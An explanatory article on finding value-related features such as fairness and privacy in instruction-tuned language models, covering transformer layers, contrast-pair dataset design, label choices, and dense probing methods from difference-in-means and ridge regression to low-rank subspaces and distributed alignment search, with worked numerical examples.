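# Locating value-related features in instruction-tuned language models with sparse and dense probes

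## What a value-related feature is and where researchers look for it

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those numbers represent. One question in the field is whether some identifiable part of the activations varies with human values at stake in the text, such as how fair it was for an employer to reject an applicant because of her surname, or whether a clinic should have kept a patient's record from his boss.

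A value-related feature is a part of a language model that tracks a value concept, meaning a human value such as fairness or privacy, as defined by a particular study's examples and labels. Researchers usually look for the feature as a direction, or a small set of directions, in the model's activations.

Most of the models in this work are instruction-tuned. A developer first trains a network to continue text from a very large collection (pre-training), then trains it further on requests paired with good answers, and often on people's preferences between answers. This second stage, called instruction tuning, turns the network into an assistant, but value concepts may already be in the network by then. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports probing work on checkpoints from the middle of pre-training, where concepts related to trustworthiness became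 readable early on. The survey's discussion of that work does not cover any fairness or privacy case.

### One layer of a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a stack of layers with the same internal plan. The model cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token position a vector from a lookup table: 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each layer then adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running vector as a channel through which all the layers communicate, and call it the residual stream. For one token position, layer l does this:

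h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + MLP output

Here h(l) is the stream as it enters the layer, and MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, which some papers call the feed-forward network. In most models, attention adds its output to the stream first, so the MLP reads a stream that already contains that output. The Pythia models, which EleutherAI built for research, compute both outputs from the same h(l). Attention and the MLP also each rescale the stream before reading it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves this step out of its equations for simplicity, as most interpretability papers do.

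Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. In the sentence "The clinic sent Maria's test results to her employer," the stream at "employer" starts with little more than the word itself. An attention head compares that position with itself and every earlier position, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and uses them to average vectors extracted from those positions. It then adds the result to the stream at "employer". Each layer runs many heads in parallel, and one of them might carry information about "test results" forward to "employer" this way.

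The MLP works on one position at a time, using only the information already there. It consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream with its own fixed input vector, passes the result through a nonlinear function, multiplies its own fixed output vector by that number, and adds the product to the stream. If a transformer has anything like a detector for "medical information reaching the wrong person", an MLP after the attention step is a natural place for it, because the relevant information isn't together at one position until then. This is a guess, since the architecture doesn't determine where such a detector would be.

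Since every step is an addition, the stream at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier heads and neurons have written. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) starts from this exact sum to chart which components can reach which others. Elhage and colleagues also conclude from it that information stays in the stream unless a later component actively removes it. So if a researcher can read fairness from the stream at layer 20, an earlier layer, such as layer 8, may have computed it.

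A site is the place within a layer where a researcher takes the activations.

| Site | What it holds | Numbers per token |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, before or after the layer | The sum of everything so far | The stream's width, e.g. 3,584 |
| Attention output | What all heads of this layer add | The stream's width |
| A single attention head | What one head gathered from the text so far | Often 64 or 128; the stream's width after the head's output matrix |
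| MLP output | What this layer's MLP adds | The stream's width |
| Neurons inside the MLP | How strongly each neuron responds | Typically four times the stream's width |

Researchers also choose which token positions to examine. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (Wang, Xiong and Shu, 2026) uses the last token of a prompt that asks for a judgment, while *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) averages over all the tokens of the model's answer. The same layer of the same model can give different results under these two methods, because the first captures the model's state just before it answers and the second captures its state while it is answering.

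### Directions, projections and probes

When researchers search for a feature, they usually assume the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a network represents a feature of its input as a direction in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) states this compactly as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where h is the activation vector and each c is a concept vector. If one of the concept vectors represented privacy, adding more of it would move h in the same direction regardless of what else the text was about.

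The projection of h onto a direction measures how far h lies along it. It is the dot product of h and u, where u is a vector of length 1 that points in that direction. With u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2, 1, 5), the projection is 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2. The 5 doesn't affect the result because u is zero in that coordinate. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) apply projection to morality in general rather than to fairness or privacy. They average the activations on 48 sentences about good acts, subtract the average on 48 sentences about bad acts, and project the activations on new text onto the difference. On 464 scenarios with existing human ratings, the projections correlated with the ratings.

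Representing a concept may take more than one direction. A subspace is the set of all vectors one can make by combining a few chosen directions, and its rank is the number of independent directions among them. A line through the origin has rank 1, and a plane through the origin has rank 2. Projecting a 3,584-dimensional vector onto a rank-3 subspace reduces it to three coordinates.

A probe is a small model that learns to predict a label from activations. The most common kind learns weights w and an offset b from labelled examples, computes w·h + b for an activation vector h, and converts the result into the probability that, for example, a disclosure was appropriate. A probe's weights are a different kind of object from an average difference between activations, like the one Cho and colleagues use, although both are lists of numbers of the same length. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain the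 distinction in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* by how each changes when we change the activations' coordinates. For example, if we double the first coordinate of every activation, the first coordinate of the difference also doubles, but the probe's first weight must halve to keep its predictions the same. The direction that best predicts privacy may therefore differ from the direction in which activations move when a case becomes more private.

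Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong form of the hypothesis (all features are linear directions) from a weak one (some are). Known counterexamples count against the strong form. For example, several models represent the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because finding a feature that isn't linear doesn't rule out that others are. Lee and colleagues therefore ask researchers to make claims about one feature, in one model, at one location, on one dataset.

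The definition of a feature affects how well a probe can find it. Researchers trained linear probes on a small transformer that had learned to play Othello. The probes reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy when the labels were "black" and "white", but 99 per cent when the labels were "mine" and "yours". The model had information about the board in both cases, but the obvious human labels didn't match how it represented that information. A probe for fairness that fails, or only partly succeeds, may have the same problem.

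### Rank and sparsity

Rank counts independent directions. Sparsity counts how many coordinates a direction or a probe is allowed to use, and the two vary separately. A single direction in the residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has rank 1, yet it will normally have non-zero entries in all 3,584 coordinates. Five MLP neurons are the opposite case: they touch five coordinates out of many thousands, and the activations they can produce between them fill a subspace of rank 5. (A probe that reads those five neurons and returns one score still computes one weighted sum, so its readout has rank 1. The rank of 5 belongs to the space it may draw on.)

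Sparsity, unlike rank, also depends on the choice of axes. The direction (1, 0) uses one coordinate, but after the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same direction becomes roughly (0.71, 0.71), which uses two. This makes counting coordinates close to meaningless in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) explains that MLP neurons can't be freely rotated in this way because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which also makes a single neuron more likely to mean something by itself. The paper calls this a privileged basis.

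Unlike a dense probe, which may use every coordinate of an activation, a sparse probe may use only a few units, so it needs a stated basis. One common basis is the neurons of a single MLP. Another is the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few active units (latents) from a large learned set. A single latent is maximally sparse in that dictionary, but its direction in the residual stream may still use every coordinate.

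### What "value" and "privacy" refer to

The word "value" has at least three technical uses here, and two of them have nothing to do with ethics. Inside an attention head, a value vector is what the head extracts from a position before averaging across positions. It is the residual stream at that position multiplied by a learned matrix, v = W_V x. Zhang and colleagues also use "value weight" for a neuron's output vector. In reinforcement learning, the training of an agent by reward, the value function gives the expected future reward from the current state. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, look for that kind of value in Qwen3-8B. They find a direction along which activations are higher when the model's current approach to a problem is going well, and pushing the activations towards the low end makes the model backtrack more.

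Han and colleagues use "value" to mean a human value, and they work with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten, which includes benevolence and power. Their "value vectors" are directions in the residual stream that separate answers expressing a value from answers that don't. The term "value vector" has a different meaning in descriptions of attention.

"Privacy" also has more than one meaning. Much of the work on privacy in language models concerns memorised data, such as whether a model will output a phone number from its training data. Wang and colleagues instead study a norm. They follow Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, in which privacy depends on whether information flows appropriately, given whom it concerns, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is and on what terms it is shared. In their example, Steve tells his close friend Nancy about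 his struggles with his sexual orientation, which is appropriate, but Nancy then tells Bob, which is not. The information is the same in both cases, so a feature that responded only to sensitive content would not distinguish them, and neither would a feature for memorised phone numbers.

Even studies of values proper use different labels. For privacy, Wang and colleagues label whether a flow of information is appropriate, while *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) treats privacy as one side of a conflict and labels which of two values the model's response preserved. Fairness labels can differ in a similar way. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) looks for demographic bias in MLP layers, meaning bias in how the model itself treats groups of people. A model could have a lot of that bias and still represent quite accurately whether the employer in a story acted fairly.

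### Three claims about a feature

A study that reports "finding" privacy in a model may mean several things. The weakest claim is that the concept is decodable, meaning that some probe can predict its label from the activations. Lee and colleagues define this precisely: a feature is linearly represented at a location if some W and b keep the average error of W h + b on the chosen data below a stated tolerance. A stronger claim is that the concept is concentrated in certain layers or heads, or in a few directions or neurons. A decodable concept may not be concentrated, because the residual stream carries information forward, so a probe can succeed at a dozen layers in a row, and the same information may be spread over thousands of neurons.

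The remaining claim is that the model uses the information at that location. To establish this, Lee and colleagues require an intervention in which changing the representation there changes the output as a change in the concept would predict. Wang's study of residual-stream communication includes a clear example of such a test, though for a skill with no moral content. In six models, deleting one two-dimensional subspace destroyed between 82 and 96 per cent of the ability to continue a repeated pattern. Even a high probe score could not have shown this effect, because probing does not change the representation.

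In the privacy study by Wang, Xiong and Shu, probes detected the privacy norm well in four instruction-tuned models, and more easily in the upper layers. The norm's representation was fairly compact but not one-dimensional, since three directions separated appropriate from inappropriate information flows much better than one did on an outside benchmark. Yet one of the four models, Llama-3.1-8B, disclosed private information in 42.5 per cent of 200 role-play scenarios. This doesn't prove that the model ignores what the probe detects. The probing prompts asked for a judgment and the role-play did not, so the model may never have computed the norm during the role-play, or it may have computed it but the pull towards a helpful answer was stronger.

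## Building examples that differ only in the value

A probe learns about fairness only from its examples and labels, so it will use anything that separates the positive examples from the negative ones. If the fair texts in a dataset are mostly about sport and the unfair ones mostly about hiring, a probe that detects sport will get a high score. Researchers guard against this with contrast pairs, which are two texts written to differ in the value concept and in as little else as possible. For fairness, a pair might be:

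- The manager ranked the applicants by test score before choosing whom to interview.
- The manager ranked the applicants by surname before choosing whom to interview.

And for privacy:

- The clinic withheld the patient's record when his employer asked for it.
- The clinic forwarded the patient's record when his employer asked for it.

Both pairs differ in more than the value. Ranking by surname is unfair, but it is also a poor way to find a good employee, so a probe might detect bad management instead of unfairness. In the privacy pair, the clinic respects privacy by sharing nothing, so a probe trained on many such pairs would learn to detect sharing. Adding "The clinic forwarded the patient's record when his surgeon asked for it" helps, because sharing is appropriate there. No single word would then be enough to classify all three sentences correctly, though a probe could still do it by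 combining evidence from "forwarded" and "employer".

Wang and colleagues built 500 matched pairs of privacy examples. Each pair keeps the person and the information the same but changes who receives the information and on what terms, so the label doesn't depend on whether anything was shared. They attribute the poor performance of a single direction to its having to represent both changes. They therefore wrote another 1,500 examples that change the recipient, the terms or the type of information one at a time.

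### What the label means

Studies of values use at least three kinds of label: whether a value is present, whether someone upholds it, and whether the speaker endorses it. The same sentence can be a positive example under one kind of label and a negative example under another.

| Sentence | Is fairness at stake? | Does the manager uphold it? | Does the speaker endorse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager ranked the applicants by test score. | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
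| The manager ranked the applicants by surname. | Yes | No | Not stated |
| The manager ranked the applicants by surname, which was unjust. | Yes | No | Yes |
| The manager ranked the applicants by surname, and quite right too. | Yes | No | No |
| The manager emailed the applicants on Tuesday. | No | – | – |

A probe that perfectly detects whether fairness is at stake would give the same output for all four ranking sentences, so it could not distinguish the two managers. One that perfectly detects endorsement would give different outputs for the third and fourth sentences, even though the manager does the same thing in both.

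*Steering Geometry* (2026) uses presence labels. It pairs an answer that expresses one of 20 values with a value-neutral answer to the same question, in a dataset of almost 26,000 examples. Wang and colleagues label whether a norm is upheld or violated. Some studies mix the label types. *VISPA* (2026), for example, asks a model for one response that strongly expresses a value and another that "deliberately avoids or opposes" it. If the value is fairness, the negatives would then include both answers that never mention fairness and answers that argue against it.

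A probe can still work when the kind of text changes. In *BACH-V* (2026), probes for particular values scored texts about their own value higher than texts about other values, for both abstract and concrete texts. A change in what the label means is more serious, because it changes the correct answers.

### ConVA's matched pairs

*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows most clearly what goes wrong when examples aren't matched. Its method, ConVA, covers Schwartz's ten basic values, which don't include fairness or privacy by name.

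For comparison, the researchers tried the obvious approach of asking GPT-4o for 100 sentences that promote a value and, separately, 100 that resist it. For the value "security", they listed the 25 most frequent context words on each side, and 22 of the 25 were unique to their side. The positive sentences often contained "online", "digital" and "financial", while the negative ones often contained "social", "individual" and "policies". A classifier trained on these sentences could therefore succeed by detecting the topic of computer security instead of the value.

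The controlled version works like this:

1. GPT-4o writes 100 positive texts on varied themes, 25 from each of four prompts. The prompts ask for first-person statements, first-person questions, third-person statements or third-person questions.
2. GPT-4o receives those texts back and writes a counterpart to each, in which the protagonist acts in the opposite way. The prompt asks it to keep the grammar and sentence structure as similar as possible, and to justify the protagonist's behaviour instead of hinting that it is wrong.
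3. The researchers recount the frequent words. For "security", 17 of the 25 now appear on both sides and 8 are unique to each.
4. Three people check ten random pairs for each value, 200 texts in all. They judged 98, 99 and 95 per cent of them suitable.
5. The researchers train a linear classifier on the activations at each layer. Its weights, scaled to length 1, become the value vector.

Requiring a justification also changes what the label covers. A ConVA-style negative for the fairness pair would be something like "The manager ranked the applicants by surname, because good families raise reliable workers." The justification prevents disapproving language from distinguishing the negative examples, but each negative now both violates fairness and defends the violation.

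On Llama-2-7b-chat, steering vectors from the matched pairs got the model to favour the target value more often than vectors from the unmatched texts did, as judged by GPT-4o. Jin and colleagues also report an average relative improvement of 29.6 per cent, but that figure is for the whole method, which includes a component that decides when to steer. Better steering is only indirect evidence about probing, because steering tests don't measure how well the classifier recognises security in somebody else's text.

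Some of the original problem probably remained, because "safe", "secure" and "peace" were still frequent only in the positive texts, so a vocabulary detector could do quite well. When Jin and colleagues decoded the security vector from Llama-3-8B-Instruct into the output tokens it promotes most, the top ten included "Installing" and "/security". They take the decoded words as a sign that each vector matches its value, but these two seem more related to software than to a safe home.

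The number of pairs also matters, more for some values than for others. Steering Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct towards hedonism or stimulation worked as well with 80 per cent of the data as with all of it, but success for achievement and power dropped by about 13 to 40 per cent.

### When one violation brings others with it

Examples matched on topic can still differ in several values at once. A clinic that forwards a record to an employer violates privacy, breaks a promise and probably breaks a law. Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *VIAS*, using scenarios that usually involve several of 21 workplace values. They first contrasted responses that followed all the relevant values with responses that disregarded them all. The resulting directions for different values were almost the same, with cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.94 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

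They then generated two responses to each scenario, one from a prompt listing every relevant value and one from a prompt omitting only the target value. They kept a pair only if a judge model found that the second response did not comply with the target value and that both responses complied with at least half of the other values. The similarities fell to between 0.09 and 0.45 in absolute size.

Both sets of numbers may be distorted. The first method can use the same pair of responses for several values, which makes their directions more similar. The stricter method kept only 384 of roughly 2,965 candidate pairs for Qwen2.5-7B, or about 18 per value. Averages over so few pairs are noisy, which makes directions less similar. Even so, changing the pairs produced very different geometry for the same models and values. A researcher who had seen only the first set of numbers might have concluded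 that the models barely distinguish between values.

### Moral content or the word "morally"

A model might complete the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong". The prompt has moral content, calls for a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A component that affects the answer could be responding to any of these three properties. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, separated them in 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the models were instruction-tuned, but all received plain text to complete rather than a chat.

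The study compares moral pairs, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, with pairs that involve a different standard. The moral pairs cover six themes, including fairness but not privacy. The other standards are prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip), etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host of a party), taste, and the quality of evidence. A descriptive group covers events where nobody's conduct is at issue, such as a harvest after rain or drought.

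The two versions of a pair differ in one to three tokens and have the same number of tokens in every model. Each pair appears once in a prompt ending in "is morally" and once in the same prompt ending in "is".

Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing which category each belonged to. A pair stayed only if at least four annotators picked the version intended as better and at least four saw the intended kind of standard. This left 227 pairs: 80 moral, 107 with another norm and 40 descriptive. In the 15 rejected pairs, a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one. The manager pair might be rejected for the same reason if annotators found ranking by surname as foolish as it is unfair. ConVA's labellers could easily have missed such a problem, because they only judged whether each text fitted its intended value.

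Liga and colleagues had already used an older set of moral pairs to pick out ten attention heads in each model that seemed specific to morality. They found these heads by activation patching, copying a head's output from the run on one version of a pair into the run on the other and measuring how far the answer moved. On the new pairs, the heads accounted for about the same share of the total effect for moral norms as for non-moral ones, such as those about tents and party manners. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with "morally" in the prompt (97.5 per cent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96).

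The sparse autoencoder latents that separated moral from neutral prompts mostly responded to the word "morally". In all 14 autoencoders, descriptive phrases followed by "is morally" activated them at 70 to 99 per cent of the level for moral phrases. Without "morally", their activation on moral phrases fell to between 1 and 33 per cent of its earlier level. In Llama-3.2-1B, replacing "typically" with "morally" at the end of neutral prompts raised average activation from 0.001 to 0.096, and the reverse replacement in moral prompts lowered it from 0.150 to 0.007.

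By contrast, the raw effects in the original search were significantly larger on moral pairs than on control pairs for 442 of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B. Most of a model's heads are unlikely to specialise in morality, and the controls explain the result because they were about things like the weather in Paris, ended in phrases such as "is typically", and had their own answer words. Averaged over all heads, effects were 2.25 times as large on the moral pairs as on these controls. When Liga and colleagues compared the moral pairs with non-moral norms in the same "is morally" prompt, the ratio was 1.03.

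They corrected for this by turning each effect into a share:

share of a head = |effect of that head| / sum of |effects| of all heads on the same pair

Suppose three heads have effects of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 on a moral pair, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 on a control pair. Each head's raw effect is twice as large on the moral pair, but the heads' shares of the total effect are 50, 25 and 25 per cent on both pairs.

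Testing components on the same pairs used to select them also inflated the results. One ratio measuring how specific the latents were fell from 17.85 to 1.92 when the analysis accounted for the selection. Picking the best layer or the best ten neurons for a probe creates the same problem, so the final test needs fresh pairs.

### Choosing tokens, labels and splits

The choice of token affects what a probe can detect. Since attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, every activation before "test score" or "surname" is identical in the two manager sentences. At "surname", a probe may just detect that word. Both sentences end with "before choosing whom to interview", so a difference at the last token is better evidence that the model has carried the information forward. But the last token needs to be neutral. Liga and colleagues read their latents at the final position, which in half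 of the main comparison was the word "morally". When they moved the cue to the start, with "Morally speaking", the latents responded barely more than with no cue.

Averaging activations over tokens dilutes the difference between two texts by including positions where they are identical, and it can also reveal text length to the probe. Liga and colleagues found that the special token at the start of a text had an activation norm of 425 to 499, against 5 to 9 elsewhere. An average that includes this token contains a large constant divided by the number of tokens, from which a probe could estimate text length. If the unfair examples are longer, the probe could classify them by length alone. Unequal lengths also distort position-by-position comparisons. More than a third of Liga and colleagues' original 73 moral pairs had versions of different lengths, and an apparent pattern in how heads received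 information turned out to depend entirely on which version was longer.

A probe can also rely on sentiment instead of the value. In the privacy pair, the clinic's correct action is "withheld", which sounds less friendly than "forwarded", so a probe that only detects pleasant language would favor the wrong action. A dataset needs pairs like this one as well as pairs in which the correct action sounds friendlier.

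Mittal and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to judge which labels applied, and had two people label 248 combinations of scenario and value. They measured agreement beyond chance with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.40 and 0.43 between the model and each person, but only 0.25 between the two people. The model was therefore no worse a judge than a person, but it's doubtful that there was one clear standard for it to match. A probe trained on such labels may partly learn the judge's biases. The risk grows when the same model also writes the examples or scores the final result, as GPT-4o did in ConVA.

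The last step is to divide the examples into a training set and a test set. If a dataset contains five rewordings of the surname sentence and a random split puts four of them in training, the probe can recognise the fifth without having learned anything general. Separating the two halves of a contrast pair can instead lower the test score, because a probe that has memorised "manager, applicants, interview" as fair will get the unfair half wrong. A grouped split avoids both problems by keeping all versions of a scenario in the same set. Stratified splits, which Wang and colleagues used, balance the labels but don't by themselves keep related texts together. Grouping should also cover scenarios used for more than one value, as many are in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026).

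Templates need grouping by word as well. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) builds 340 gender pairs by putting eight word pairs, such as man/woman and uncle/aunt, into sentences about professions, traits and activities. Each word pair therefore turns up about 42 times. Holding out new professions would leave "man" and "woman" on both sides of the split, whereas holding out uncle/aunt would test whether the probe has learned more than a few words. (These labels record only which group a sentence mentions, not how anyone treats it.)

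### Rewording, cue words and unseen scenarios

A dataset should include reworded cases, such as "Candidates with the right family name went to the top of her list." It should also include cases without words like "fair", "discriminate" or "confidential", since a probe that fails on those cases was probably relying on such words. Retraining on shuffled labels can't replace this check, because shuffling also breaks the link between these words and the labels. Distinguishing fairness from badness in general requires examples of other values.

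Testing on unseen scenarios is the hardest check, and scores usually drop. Wang and colleagues' privacy probes were nearly perfect on their own templates but reached an AUROC of at most 0.84 on CONFAIDE, an outside benchmark. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. When Liga and colleagues applied a direction from their original moral pairs to everyday scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, it separated acceptable from unacceptable conduct with an AUROC of only 0.67 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.71 in Llama-3.1-8B.

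Close variants of a scenario can show more precisely what a probe has learned. Liga and colleagues wrote 23 sets of "twins" in which only the person at risk changes. For example, a driver sets off without fastening either a child's seatbelt or their own. A classifier had been trained on the main pairs to recognise which standard applied, and without retraining it picked out the moral twin 90 per cent of the time. The twins shared a topic and nearly all their words, so the classifier can't have relied on those alone. A similar test for privacy would compare the employer and the surgeon asking for the same record.

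## Dense probes, from one direction to a low-rank subspace

After recording activations for fair and unfair texts, a researcher turns them into a direction or a subspace. Several methods do this, and they can return nearly perpendicular directions from the same data because they optimise different things.

### Difference in means

The simplest method subtracts one average activation from the other:

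d = mean(h over fair texts) − mean(h over unfair texts)

Suppose activations have three coordinates. The fair texts give (2, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 1), and the unfair texts give (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). The averages are (2.5, 1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so their difference is d = (2, 0.5, 0).

To classify a new activation, take its dot product with d and compare the result with a threshold. A natural threshold is the score of the point halfway between the two averages, (1.5, 0.75, 0.5), which is 3.375. A new activation of (2, 0, 2) scores 4, so the probe classifies it as fair. (Dividing d by its length of 2.06 turns the score into a proper projection, 1.94 against a threshold of 1.64, and the verdict stays the same.)

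The two averages lie further apart along d than along any other direction. The method does not account for how widely the examples scatter around those averages. In this example, the third coordinate varies from text to text but does not affect the score, because both averages have the same value for it.

### Regression probes

A regression probe chooses its weights to predict the labels. With y = 1 for fair and y = −1 for unfair, linear regression minimises

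sum of (w·h + b − y)² + λ|w|²

When λ is zero, this is ordinary least squares. When λ is positive, it is ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Logistic regression, the more common choice for yes/no labels, converts w·h + b into a probability p, sets y to 1 or 0, and minimises

−sum of [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ|w|²

On the four activations above, least squares gives w = (1, 0, −1) and b = −1, which predicts every label exactly. But the new activation (2, 0, 2) scores 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, which classifies it as unfair, the opposite of the first result. The third coordinate has the same average in both classes, but it gets as much weight as the first because the two rise together within each class. Subtracting one from the other cancels variation unrelated to fairness.

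*The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which studies true and false statements, describes the same behaviour in logistic regression. If another feature varies along a direction that isn't perpendicular to the truth direction, the probe tilts away from the truth direction to reduce interference. This improves prediction, but the probe's direction then differs from the direction in which activations move when a statement becomes true.

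For two-class labels, one formula covers least squares, ridge regression and the difference in means:

w ∝ (C + (λ/n) I)⁻¹ d

Here C is the covariance matrix of the activations, n is the number of examples and I is the identity matrix. At λ = 0 the probe fully corrects d for how the coordinates vary together. As λ grows, the correction weakens and the direction of w approaches that of d.

| Probe | Weights | Angle to d | Verdict on (2, 0, 2) |
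|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (λ = 0) | (1, 0, −1) | 47° | Unfair |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | (0.69, 0.30, −0.27) | 22° | Unfair |
| Ridge, λ = 10 | (0.27, 0.08, −0.02) | 5° | Fair |
| Difference in means | (2, 0.5, 0) | 0° | Fair |

### More coordinates than examples

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, and value datasets often have only a few hundred examples. Infinitely many weight vectors will then usually fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels were shuffled. Least squares therefore has no unique solution, and logistic regression without a penalty has none, because once the classes are perfectly separated, scaling up the weights always lowers the loss further. Regularisation, such as the ridge penalty, therefore helps determine which direction the probe finds.

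Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain what goes wrong without it. They rewrite the activations in terms of principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The weight on one component is then

weight = covariance with the label / (variance + λ/n)

A component unrelated to the label will still have a small covariance with it by chance. If the component's variance is tiny, dividing by it produces a large weight. For example, with 400 examples and a label whose standard deviation is 1, an unrelated component with a standard deviation of 1 typically gets a weight of about 0.05, while one with a standard deviation of 0.01 gets about 5. With λ set to 4, both weights are about 0.05.

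Emneby and colleagues tested this on a task with no moral content, reading people's birth years from Llama-2-7B's activations. They had 8,000 names for 4,096 coordinates, which is more examples per coordinate than most value studies have. When they held out a fifth of the names, the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 on the training names to 0.38 on the held-out names, while the ridge probe's error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. They also copied the component along each direction from one person's activation into another's. If this worked, the model would predict the first person's decade for the second person. The error was 13.7 with the least-squares direction, the same as with no intervention, and 7.1 with the ridge direction.

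Held-out accuracy doesn't always reveal a bad direction. In a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, the least-squares probe predicted held-out data better than the ridge probe, but changing the activations along its directions had almost no effect on the output. Emneby and colleagues therefore suggest choosing λ by the effect of an intervention. Their theory covers numerical targets and leaves logistic probes for later work, so the advice is less certain for a binary label such as fair/unfair.

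The difference in means, d, doesn't require dividing by small variances, but it still has sampling error. Suppose each of 3,584 independent coordinates has a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and there are 55 fair and 55 unfair texts. The random error in d is then about √(3,584 × 2/55) = 11.4 long. If the true difference is also 11.4 long, the estimated direction will be about 45° off. With 1,000 texts in each class, it would be about 13° off. Contrast pairs reduce this error because whatever the two texts share, such as the topic, cancels in the subtraction.

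### A subspace from pair differences

Contrast pairs also offer a way to get more than one direction. For each pair, subtract the unfair activation from the fair one, and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix D. A singular value decomposition factors it as

D = U S Vᵀ

The first k columns of V span the k-dimensional subspace that captures the most of the differences' total squared length. The squared entries of S give the amount each column captures.

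Pairing the example activations in order gives differences of (2, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 0). The top direction, (0.97, 0.26, 0), accounts for 95 per cent of the differences' total squared length and is nearly parallel to the difference in means. The second direction, (−0.26, 0.97, 0), accounts for the rest.

Standard principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average before finding directions. Doing that here would change the differences to (0, −0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0) and make (0, 1, 0) the top direction. That direction describes how the pairs differ from each other and leaves out most of what they have in common. Without the subtraction, swapping the fair and unfair halves of a pair leaves V unchanged, so researchers need the labels to identify the fair end of each direction.

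A second direction can help a probe distinguish between kinds of violation. Suppose that sending a medical record to the wrong person shifts the activation by (2, 0), while sending it on the wrong terms shifts it by (0, 2). The average shift is (1, 1). Each violation moves the activation by only 1.41 along that line instead of 2, and both change the score equally, so the score doesn't show which violation occurred. The two coordinates together do. Wang and colleagues gave this explanation for their privacy result, in which three directions worked much better than one.

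A linear classifier on three coordinates still uses a single direction inside the subspace, but it learns only three weights and an offset instead of thousands of weights, which matters a lot when there are few examples. A nonlinear classifier could use the extra coordinates more fully, for instance by flagging a disclosure if either the recipient or the terms are wrong.

Researchers can choose the rank k by looking for a sharp drop in the singular values, but a large singular value may just reflect tone or length. A safer method is to raise k until performance on unseen scenarios stops improving, then test the chosen k on another set of scenarios.

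The difference in means gives only one direction per two-class label. A researcher can find more without pairs by training a probe, projecting its direction out of the activations, and training again on what is left. This is called iterative nullspace projection. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses a variant to separate a general truth direction from domain-specific ones. Steering with the domain-specific directions worked substantially better, although the general one may be enough for monitoring. Fairness might split the same way, with one direction common to hiring, grading and sharing out food, and others specific to each.

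### Distributed alignment search

All the methods so far ask how activations vary with a label. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, asks which subspace changes the model's output when its contents change. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a learned basis. It works like this:

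1. Take two inputs, a source and a target, and record the activation of each at the same site.
2. Replace the part of the target's activation that lies in a candidate subspace with the corresponding part of the source's: h′ = h_target − P h_target + P h_source, where P projects onto the subspace.
3. Continue the run from h′ and compare the output with the one expected if only the variable of interest had changed.
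4. Adjust the subspace by gradient descent to make the two outputs agree, and repeat over many pairs.

If the candidate subspace is the first axis, the source is (3, 1, 1) and the target is (0, 1, 0), then h′ is (3, 1, 0). A change in the model's verdict from "unfair" to "fair" would count in favour of that axis. The final score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of test pairs on which the output is as expected.

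DAS does not select a direction that the model doesn't use, even when that direction predicts a label very well. In the birth-year experiment, the least-squares direction was 84.7° from the one DAS found, while the best ridge direction was 26.3° from it. Emneby and colleagues had chosen the ridge penalty by its intervention effect, which favours agreement with DAS, but they could adjust only the penalty this way.

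DAS needs a task on which the model's output depends on the concept, and a rank for the subspace. In the original version, researchers find the rank by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces this search with Boundless DAS, which learns a mask with values between 0 and 1 that sets how much of each rotated coordinate to swap.

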